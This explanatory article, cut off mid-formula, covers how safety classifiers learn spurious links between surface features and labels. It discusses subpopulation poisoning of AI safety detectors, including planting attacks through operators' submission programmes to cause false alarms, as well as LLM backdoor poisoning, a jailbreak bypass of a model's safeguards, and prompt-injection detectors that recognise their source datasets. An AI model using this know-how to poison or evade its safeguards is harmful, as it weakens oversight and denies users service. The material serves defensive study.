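# Spurious features and subpopulation attacks in training data

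## Classifiers, false alarms and poisoned training data

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. An email filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a digit reader maps each image to a number from 0 to 9. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to catch harmful requests. Suppose that after a routine update, one of these classifiers starts to block every question that mentions a certain airline. It blocks a customer's question about the baggage allowance and a student's question about when the airline was founded. It still allows questions about other airlines and catches requests for help with a weapon. The classifier learned to block questions about the airline from its training data, either by accident or because somebody planted the pattern there.

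The classifier in this example has only two labels, harmful and harmless, so it is a detector that raises an alarm on any input it labels harmful. The operator decides what happens after an alarm. Some chatbots refuse to answer, while others pass the question to a weaker model.

A detector learns from a training set, which *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes as a list of inputs paired with their labels. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit those labels, in the hope that the model will also work on inputs outside the list. Training doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if a hundred harmless questions about an airline are labeled "harmful", a model that calls such questions harmful fits the data better than one that doesn't.

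A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless input, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that trigger one. This average can hide a large increase within a small group of inputs. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 harmless questions a day, 200 of which mention the airline. Before the update, the detector blocks 500 questions, including one that mentions the airline, so the false positive rate is 0.5% both overall and for questions about the airline. After the update, it blocks all 200 questions about the airline, which brings the total to 699. The overall rate rises only to 0.7%, while the rate for questions about the airline rises to 100%.

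The airline's name is a surface feature, a property of the input that does not make it harmful or harmless. Formats and subject areas can be surface features too. A model has learned a spurious association (many papers say "shortcut") when it links such a feature to a label and the link holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Heavy blocking on one subject is not enough to show that a model has learned a spurious association. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its detectors blocked nearly every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose this, expecting many false alarms and accepting them so that it could release the model for other uses.

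Questions about the airline also form a subpopulation. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together under some measure of distance. A crude measure could assign distance zero to any two questions that name the airline and distance one to a pair in which only one does. The measure can also use the model's representation of each input, which is the list of numbers that encodes it, and the group may then have no obvious name. In both cases, the members are natural inputs that ordinary people send without meaning to trigger anything.

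### How outsiders' data reaches a training set

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers who want large, fresh datasets give attackers several ways to do this.

The web gives attackers the widest opening to add training data. Jagielski and colleagues cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Google's word-prediction models, which learn from data on Android phones. An attacker with a few Reddit accounts or a few phones could add data to either. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also warns, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. At least one group seems to have tried something similar. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*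 reports that the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites and social media accounts tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda, and that researchers later found popular chatbots citing its domains. These citations are weak evidence that the propaganda entered training data, because a chatbot can also look up a page while it answers.

User reports are a narrower channel into the training data, but they come already labeled, since each click on "not spam" can become a training example. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described how spammer groups reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Gmail's filter faced at least four such campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Conversations can also be used to train detectors. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks users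 to let it train on their chats, partly to make its detectors more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

Operators also collect attacks on purpose, because a detector trained on old attacks misses new ones, and they retrain the detector on what they gather. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and it set up a programme through which security researchers can submit further attacks. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though the report was honest and the retraining deliberate.

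A developer who has collected only a few attacks can expand the training set with synthetic data by having a language model write variants of each attack. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safety rules. The detector's training data included an average of three synthetic examples for every collected attack. Anything an outsider plants in a collected attack can also appear in its variants.

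These channels differ in who sets the label. In malware classification, NIST notes, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method determine whether it is labeled malicious, so an attacker chooses only the examples. Someone who reports a message as spam chooses both the example and the label. With collected attacks, the outsider has no say over the label, but every accepted submission is labeled "harmful", the label an attacker needs to cause false alarms. The attacker must still get past the operator's check that a submission really is an attack. Huang and colleagues assumed such a check, with a separate model as the judge.

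NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, and it names only a few documented cases. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers attacked Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that classifiers would mislabel it. All three systems kept learning from new data after release. The Gmail attackers wanted harmful material to get through, which is the opposite of a false alarm.

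### What a poisoner may want

An attacker's crudest goal is to lower accuracy everywhere until nobody can use the model. This is called an availability attack. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could make SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from users' mail, useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. NIST notes that developers can usually detect an availability attack from the performance figures they already track.

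A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated this, by keeping victims from receiving specific emails. The rest of the mail can arrive as usual, so overall accuracy barely changes, but the attacker has to know in advance which inputs matter.

A subpopulation attack falls between these two, making the model fail on one group and work normally outside it. Jagielski and colleagues relate the three attacks precisely with a filter function, which returns 1 for every input in the group and 0 for every other input. If the filter selects a single input, the attack is targeted, and if it selects every input, it is an availability attack. In a subpopulation attack, the filter selects something in between, and the failure must carry over to inputs that nobody has written yet, such as next month's questions about the airline. The attacker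 wants high target damage, which is the rise in error inside the group, and low collateral damage, which is the rise in error outside it.

For a detector, only the harmless half of the group can trigger false alarms. A harmful request that mentions the airline should trigger an alarm, and it still does after the poisoning. The false positive rate among the harmless requests therefore shows the damage more clearly than the error over the whole group.

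In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger and later puts that trigger into an input. NIST traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets, a 2017 demonstration that added a small patch and a false label to some of an image classifier's training images. The classifier learned to give that label to any image with the patch. It behaved normally on images without the patch, so an attacker would have to get the patch into the picture. A subpopulation attack doesn't require anyone to change the input. The distinction is less clear when a backdoor's trigger is an ordinary word, because the airline's customers will then use it themselves.

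Usage is not settled, and the same event can fit two terms. NIST classifies subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning, whereas Huang and colleagues call blocking a single subject a form of availability attack, because users of that subject lose the service.

The simplest method for several of these goals is label flipping, in which the attacker adds ordinary examples under a wrong label. For a subpopulation attack, the examples come from the chosen group. Miller and colleagues distinguish such examples, which are typical of their domain apart from the label, from poisoned data that doesn't belong in the domain, like a picture of a bird in a collection of vehicles. A person skimming the inputs would probably notice the bird, but to notice a flipped label they would also have to read the label and judge it wrong.

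### Two bases for a poisoning rate

Papers on poisoning report how much of the data the attacker supplied, but they do not all use the same denominator. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 100 of which belong to the target group, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned examples aimed at that group. The poisoning rate is 1% when measured against the original training set and 100% when measured against the group.

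The number of poisoned examples relative to the group's size is a better guide to what the model learns about that group. Jagielski and colleagues write this ratio as α, so an attack on a group of *m* training examples adds α*m* poisoned ones. If the original labels were correct, label flipping leaves a share α/(1 + α) of the group's labels wrong, which is a third at α = 0.5, half at α = 1 and two thirds at α = 2. An attacker can therefore make most of a small group's labels wrong while adding only a small fraction of the whole training set. This is part of why Jagielski and colleagues distinguish their attack from earlier availability and backdoor attacks, which they say needed a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%.

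Huang and colleagues calculate the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set. The set held 6,000 examples, so a rate of 1% means about 60 poisoned examples. Each collected attack became three examples on average, so 18 planted attacks were enough. To convert their 1% into a group rate, one would need to know how many clean examples share the targeted feature. If six did, 60 poisoned examples would give a group rate of 1,000%. If none did, the group rate would be undefined, and the poisoned examples would be the only evidence about that feature in this round of training.

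Sometimes the number of poisoned examples is more useful than either percentage. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports on a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. The attack worked equally well on larger models, even though they trained on far more clean data and the poisoned documents were a much smaller fraction of the total. The study concerned language models that react to a trigger, and its result may not carry over to detectors that raise false alarms. It is still a good reason to ask for the count when someone quotes a small percentage.

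### Why anyone would want false alarms

An attacker's motives for causing false alarms are less obvious than the motives for making a detector miss something, but Huang and colleagues offer several.

One is to take a service away from people who use it for a particular subject. If the detector flags most questions about molecular biology, the chatbot becomes nearly useless to molecular biologists, however good the underlying model is. Something similar happened without an attacker in Fable 5's early months, when people who asked about lab results or symptoms could be switched to a less capable model. Anthropic narrowed the detector in August 2026, and in its tests these switches fell by about 85%.

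Another motive is to harm a named company. If a chatbot doesn't answer normal questions about a firm, the firm loses the customers it would have gained through the chatbot. Bursztein saw the same motive in older systems, where people abused feedback tools to get a competitor's legitimate content flagged, or to take revenge. His examples are a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor and a flood of one-star ratings for CNN's app. They show that the motive exists, but neither shows anyone using feedback to retrain a classifier.

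The last motive is indirect, in that an attacker who wants harmful requests to get through might begin by causing harmless ones to be blocked. A detector typically computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If false alarms become intolerable, the operator can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more real attacks.

Operators do feel this pressure. When users objected to Fable 5's restrictions in June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that false positives might increase as the company refined its classifiers, and that it was working to reduce them "as fast as possible". For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. But such pressure may not make operators careless.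 In the biology case, Anthropic rewrote the detector's rules, retrained it on new data, and says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. An operator with time to do that can cut false alarms without simply moving the threshold, so the indirect motive, though plausible, depends on the operator taking the easier option.

The kind of attack also depends on the motive. An attacker who hopes the operator will loosen the detector needs frequent, widely noticed false alarms, while one who wants to hurt a single company needs them to go unnoticed for as long as possible. Huang and colleagues point out that the provider is less likely to notice an attack with a narrower target. In the airline example, the update caused 199 extra alarms among 100,000 harmless questions, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary drift. The airline's customers would notice sooner,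 but each sees only one refusal and cannot tell that other airlines' customers are getting answers.

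## Why training ties labels to surface features

Training can tie a label to a company's name even when every label in the training set is correct. Suppose a detector learns from 3,000 harmless and 3,000 harmful texts. An airline's name appears in six of the harmless texts, which are ordinary customer questions. It also appears in 60 of the harmful ones, which are real attacks that somebody rewrote to include the name and then planted. A reviewer who checked those 60 would find their labels correct. The planted texts make up only 1% of the training set, but 60 of the 66 texts that contain the name are harmful, which is 91%.

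### How the name gains weight

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that makes the next step easy to follow. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and turns the sum *s* into a probability that the text is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of zero gives a probability p of 50%, and the detector flags any text above that. The loss is −ln p on a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) on a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

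Training lowers the total loss by changing the weights in small steps. For each weight, it computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss would grow if that weight increased, then moves the weight in the opposite direction. In logistic regression, the gradient for the name's weight is the sum of (p − y) over only the texts that contain the name, which leaves out the other 5,934. Here p is the predicted probability that a text is harmful, and y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one.

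If all weights start at zero, then p is 0.5 for every text. Each of the 60 harmful texts adds −0.5 to the sum and each of the six harmless ones adds +0.5, so the gradient is −30 + 3 = −27. Because the gradient is negative, training raises the weight. If the detector used no other words, the weight would keep rising until the average p on the 66 texts reached 60/66, or 0.91. The weight would then be about ln(60/6), or 2.3, and the loss on these texts would have fallen from about 46 to 20.

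A weight of 2.3 multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by about ten. If the other words in a harmless question add up to −1, the detector gives it a 27% probability of harm without the name. Adding the name raises the sum to 1.3 and the probability to 79%, which causes a false alarm. A question whose other words add up to −3 goes from 5% to 33% and still gets through. The name therefore causes false alarms mainly on questions that already looked slightly suspicious.

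Real attacks contain other words that help identify them, and those gain weight at the same time. Suppose these words have already brought p to 0.95 on each planted text and to 0.05 on each of the six harmless ones. The gradient for the name is now 60 × (−0.05) + 6 × 0.05 = −2.7, so its weight still rises, but at a tenth of the original speed. The better the detector recognises the planted attacks by their content, the less weight the name gains.

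Even if the detector flags all six harmless texts that contain the name, those six errors in 6,000 texts lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Setting some of the data aside for testing doesn't help either. A random fifth of this dataset would contain about 12 planted texts and one harmless text with the name, so a detector that flags every text containing the name would get 12 of those 13 right.

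### A test for a single feature

An operator can look for such a word before training. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the assumption that in a language task no single word should carry information about the label. If the two labels are equally common, a word should then appear with each of them about half the time. Their test measures how far a word departs from this:

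z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the given label, and p₀ is the expected share. For the airline's name, z is (0.909 − 0.5) / √(0.25/66), or about 6.6.

Whether a z of 6.6 is high enough to flag the name depends on how many words the operator tests, because a few will look skewed by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 1% and divided that level by the number of words, which gives a threshold z of about 5. The name is well above that threshold. With 30 planted texts instead of 60, its z would be 4.0 and the test would miss it, but logistic regression could still give it a weight of up to 1.6.

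The test also can't distinguish an attack from careless data collection. Gardner and colleagues model biased collection as discarding, with probability *r*, each text that has a certain word and the "wrong" label. The other label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining texts with that word. At r = 0.9 this share is 0.91, so planting 60 attacks skews the name as much as discarding nine in ten of the harmless texts that mention it. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the skew and only makes it easier to detect.

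When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs that a model must label as entailment, contradiction or neutral, they found very many skewed words, including plain ones such as "for" and "to". To check whether a trained model used them, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each label, and fed them one at a time to a language model trained on SNLI. The high-z words raised the probability of their label more than the low-z words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, with a different model, the gap was only 2.2 points. A single word is a strange input for a model that expects two sentences, and Gardner and colleagues concede that the words may matter less in context.

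### What neural networks learn first

Neural networks can combine words, so they could judge what a text asks for instead of relying on the name. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks can ignore such alternatives completely. In the paper, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from it. One piece is enough if all harmful inputs lie above some value of the feature and all harmless ones below it, but the boundary needs two if one class lies in the middle with the other on both sides. A name is either present or absent, so by this measure it is as simple as a feature can be.

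Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer trained on artificial data. One coordinate of each input predicts the label perfectly using a decision boundary with one linear piece, another needs a boundary with two, and the rest are noise. They prove that, with high probability, the trained network relies almost entirely on the simpler coordinate, while the weights on the other stay close to their random starting values.

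In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, every image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and their accuracy stayed the same when the photographs were shuffled between images. The networks had learned only the digits, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the complex features always did. The networks still used the simple feature, and their accuracy stayed at about 95%.

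Shah and colleagues hypothesized that spurious features in real data are simple, but they didn't prove it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias more rigorously, but again for networks with one hidden layer. The digit experiment also had the digit in every image, whereas the name in the airline example is missing from 99% of the texts, so no network could fit that dataset with the name alone. Simplicity bias makes it plausible that a network would use the name on the 66 texts that have it, but these experiments don't test that.

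A second explanation, gradient starvation, extends the arithmetic above, in which the name's gradient fell from −27 to −2.7 once the model could mostly predict the label from other words. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue that once a network classifies an example correctly with one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, and other features in it stop gaining weight. They prove this for a simplified network whose output is linear in its parameters, with two labels, two features that overlap slightly in the data, and the same kind of loss as in logistic regression. Under these conditions, strengthening the stronger feature further lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

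They also trained ordinary networks on data with a known shortcut. In one task, the network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network got 91.1% right in training and 23.7% in the test, while one trained on grey images got 73.0% in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than the digit's shape did, which weakens this result as evidence for starvation. In a second task, identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, who made up 1,387 of about 162,000 training images.

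For a rare name, starvation mostly works in the other direction. The detector learns to recognize attacks from 2,940 harmful texts without the name, and as it learns, the planted texts stop adding to the name's weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, describes frequent features starving rare ones. The name should gain more weight if the planted attacks don't resemble the other harmful texts, which may well happen when an operator collects attacks because the current detector misses them.

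### Why a network learns from rare examples at all

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason why a good learner shouldn't treat 66 odd texts as noise, even if learners tend to favor frequent features. It describes each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species from many angles. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once.

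If a training set of n examples contains only one from some group, a learner can't distinguish whether that group makes up about 1/n of all inputs, so that more of its members will probably appear later, or is so rare that none ever will. In a long-tailed distribution, groups of the first kind add up to a substantial share of all inputs. To do well on that share, a learner has to memorise single examples from both kinds of group, even though those from the very rare groups are useless. By Feldman's definition, a learner memorises a label to the extent that including the example in the training set makes the learner more likely to predict that label.

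In this model, he proves that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus a fixed amount for every training example it gets wrong that is the only one from its group. For a typical long-tailed distribution with 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, that amount is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their group, and a learner that doesn't fit them ends up about 7% less accurate than it could be.

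The proof extends to groups of similar inputs, such as questions about an airline, only if the learner's answer on one member of a group is tied to its answers on the others, a condition Feldman calls coupling. He shows that certain linear classifiers meet this condition and argues that deep networks are "likely" to. A poisoner also needs coupling, because a detector that memorised the 60 planted texts one by one would not flag a new question about baggage.

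Feldman also considers wrong labels. If a mislabeled example belongs to a group with many correctly labeled members, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one would hurt its accuracy. But the airline has only six harmless texts and 60 harmful ones, so a learner that relies on the rest of the group will choose "harmful". *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that bad examples look the same during training as useful examples of a rare group, so statistics alone won't help the operator. Jagielski and colleagues built their impossibility theorem for defences on Feldman's model.

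Evidence from real networks supports part of this account. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang estimated how much each training example affects the others, and found that networks memorise some images that clearly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is still unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

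### How few examples are enough

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how many examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They used three standard image datasets, two with 60,000 training images and one with 50,000. In each dataset, they chose a class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand of its training images. Some patterns were small shapes in one place, and others were faint or strong noise across the whole image. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than ten percentage points.

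With the strongest noise pattern, this count rose significantly by the time three training images contained the pattern, in all three datasets and for both classes that Yang and colleagues tried. The small shapes were harder to learn. Accuracy on unmodified test images barely changed. When they added the pattern to test images from other classes, accuracy dropped more clearly once the training set contained 10 to 100 images with the pattern. Three images are therefore enough to shift a network's probabilities, but changing many of its answers usually takes more.

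The patterns were artificial, so the researchers also tested natural features, using photographs of 60 kinds of object in settings such as autumn, grass and water. They removed every training image with one setting and put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. Then they counted how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind. Putting back ten images caused a significant increase in these mistakes in five of nine trials. The effect was much weaker than with the strong noise pattern, but it is probably the better guide to what a rare feature does in practice.

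Yang and colleagues also analyze a linear model in which the effect appears abruptly as soon as any examples contain the pattern, provided that the pattern is strong and varies little. They don't claim that this holds for neural networks. A company's name is that kind of pattern, though, because people spell it the same way almost every time.

These counts are hard to transfer to the airline example for two reasons. The experiments all used images, and the pattern or setting never appeared in a training image of another class, whereas the airline appears in six harmless texts that count against the association. An attacker who picks a company absent from the training set would be closer to the experiments' conditions.

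### Fine-tuned language models

Operators often build a detector by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on their own labeled examples. The model can learn surface features that are common in those examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on about 4,000 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative review did. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that when developers fine-tune image-and-text models to refuse harmful requests, the models learn to associate certain words in the question with refusal. They then refuse harmless questions too, which is closer to the problem of false alarms in a detector.

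The effect isn't universal. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models after training with spurious correlations at 10% and at 90%. Performance was often but not always worse at the higher level. On one instruction-following task, the average accuracy of three models trained on pairs of better and worse answers fell from 40.1% to 37.1%. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which uses language models to predict who is susceptible to misinformation, measured how often the predicted label changed after shortcut features were removed from the inputs. On one dataset, the label almost never changed if only the model's final layer had been trained. Training the whole model made changes more common, and on a second dataset one such model changed its answer in 11% of cases.

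These studies concern features that are far more common than a name in 1% of the texts. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns that recur across training examples, a search that would probably miss such a name. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to learn rare links. A spurious link is unexpected for a model already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so it should produce a larger gradient than the real task does. But the method assumes this, and the paper does not show it. Poisoning experiments test more directly whether models learn rare links, and the one by Huang and colleagues uses the same 1% rate as the airline example.

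### When a feature counts as spurious

The airline's name is an easy case because nearly all real questions about the airline are harmless. For other features, researchers disagree about what "spurious" should mean. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that in language understanding every link between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing" in a film review, which usually comes with praise, but a competent reader knows it can also be sarcastic. They concede that a company that only wants to sort reviews would do well to use the word.

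Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that not all such links have the same status, and considers causation by asking whether the label would change if only the feature changed. For example, a customer's question about baggage is just as harmless if it names a different airline. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features in language don't work like the airline's name. Deleting "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning, even though "not" on its own doesn't determine the label. A detector should ignore the airline's name, but it can't ignore "kill", which is harmless in a question about stopping a computer process and may be central to a harmful request.

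Some definitions depend instead on whether the link holds outside the dataset. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) calls a feature spurious only if it doesn't predict the label. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which don't cause each other but both follow the phases of the moon, so one remains a useful sign of the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates links that exist in the world, such as waterbirds in front of water, from those that a dataset creates, such as a photographer's signature on all the waterbird pictures. It calls a spurious link a "shortcut" only if a model relies on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues used the same word in the title of *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

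The choice of definition affects what an operator does with the data. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that balancing features across labels too little leaves spurious links in place, while balancing them too much throws away useful information. Suppose that criminals often impersonate a certain bank, and that 600 of 1,000 training texts with the bank's name are phishing messages, the same share as in live traffic. Because the link is real, a detector that uses it will catch more phishing. But if the detector blocks every message that names the bank, it also blocks the 400 in every 1,000 that are harmless, and the bank's customers are no better off than the airline's. The single-feature test gives the bank's name a z of 6.3, almost the same as the 6.6 for the airline's name, so to tell which name somebody planted, an operator has to look at how people use the names outside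 the training set.

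## False alarms that nobody planted: toxicity filters and prompt detectors

Ordinary data collection can link a harmless word to a label as strongly as a poisoning attack can. Jigsaw, a Google company that works on online moderation, trained a classifier to flag toxic comments and found that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced these false alarms to the training set, which held 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of the discussion. Many of the people who wrote "gay" on those pages were insulting someone, so correct labels would not have prevented the problem.

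The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 370 of the roughly 640 training comments containing the word, or 58%, were toxic. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "homosexual" four times, while "atheist" was about equally common in both. The classifier was a neural network that could have used the surrounding words, but the training set had too few harmless comments with these terms for it to learn to do so.

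As in the airline example, an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. If the classifier flagged all 70 or so harmless comments containing "gay" among the 31,866 in the test set, the overall false positive rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity word. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever fills the gap, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. With about 50 identity words, the templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Two sentences from the same template differ only in the identity word, so any difference in their scores must come from that word. The drawback is that the sentences are simpler than what people write in real arguments.

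### What AUC can hide

The classifier's performance was measured by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The original classifier had an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary comments and 0.952 on the templates, neither of which suggests a problem.

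The paper uses an invented example to show how AUC can mislead. A model scores comments that contain "tall", "average" or "short", and gives much higher scores to those with "short". Within each group, toxic comments still mostly score higher than harmless ones, so each group has an AUC of 0.93. When the groups are combined, many harmless comments about short people score higher than toxic comments about tall people, and the AUC falls to 0.79. An operator who checked each group's AUC separately would miss this problem.

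Dixon and colleagues therefore also fixed one threshold for each classifier, computed the false positive rate for every identity word, and added up the absolute differences between these rates and the overall rate. The total for the original classifier was 74.13. Each word can add at most 1 per copy of the classifier, so the total must cover all ten copies they trained. The average difference is then about 15 percentage points per word.

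To repair the data, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the skewed words. They assumed these passages were harmless, and when they checked 1,000, 99.5% were. Toxic comments tended to be short, so they balanced the data separately at each length, until comments with a given word were toxic no more often than comments in general. As a control, they trained another ten copies with 4,620 random article passages instead.

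The balanced data brought the total down to 52.94, or about 10 percentage points per word, while the random passages left it slightly higher than before, at 77.72. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. The comparison with random passages shows that the choice of passages mattered, but more than two thirds of the unevenness remained after balancing.

Whether a biased score harms anyone also depends on what a website does with it. If the site deletes every comment above the threshold, people can't easily discuss being gay there. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first, harmless comments containing the word "gay" might be published sooner than others.

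Later work moved from templates to real comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had crowd workers label the identities mentioned in a large set of online comments. Using measures that don't depend on a threshold, they found further and sometimes subtler bias in publicly available models. Other researchers found that markers of African American English in a friendly greeting can also set off a toxicity detector, so the surface feature need not be an identity word.

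### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Dixon and colleagues wrote their word list by hand, so they could find only the associations they thought to look for. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for associations without such a list by removing whole datasets from training. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input, for example in an email the model reads for its user.

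Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and part of his paper compares his own detector with other companies' products. This gives him a commercial reason to find fault with existing detectors, but his main result is about how his own detector fails, and he released the code for others to check.

Fomin's detector uses logistic regression, as in the airline example, but its inputs are activations instead of words. Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. In the main experiment, he took them from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message.

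Researchers usually test such a detector with five-fold cross-validation. They mix all the datasets, split the mixture into five parts, and test on each part in turn after training on the other four. The detector's AUC in this test was 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others, and the AUC fell to 0.912. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, the detector would give the harmless prompt the higher maliciousness score in about 4 pairs in the first test and 88 in the second.

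This is partly because of how people build these datasets. Fomin merged two closely related ones, leaving 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A detector can therefore label a prompt from any of these eleven datasets correctly by recognising its source, without using what the prompt asks for. This shortcut raises cross-validation scores because prompts from every source appear in both training and testing.

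One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. The detector flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but sampling is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. A company that relied on the first figure and installed this detector on its own mail would get far more false alarms than it expected.

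Single-label datasets don't explain the whole drop. Across five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset being tested was left out of training. AUC also fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points with activations from three other language models. The exact size of the AUC drop is somewhat uncertain, though, because Fomin pooled scores from separately trained detectors to get one AUC. The best threshold varied widely between detectors, so some of the 88 wrong pairs may reflect different score scales rather than worse detection.

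### Retention and the fixes that failed

To find out what the detector relied on, Fomin needed features that a person could interpret. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. He trained the detector on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset:

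rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

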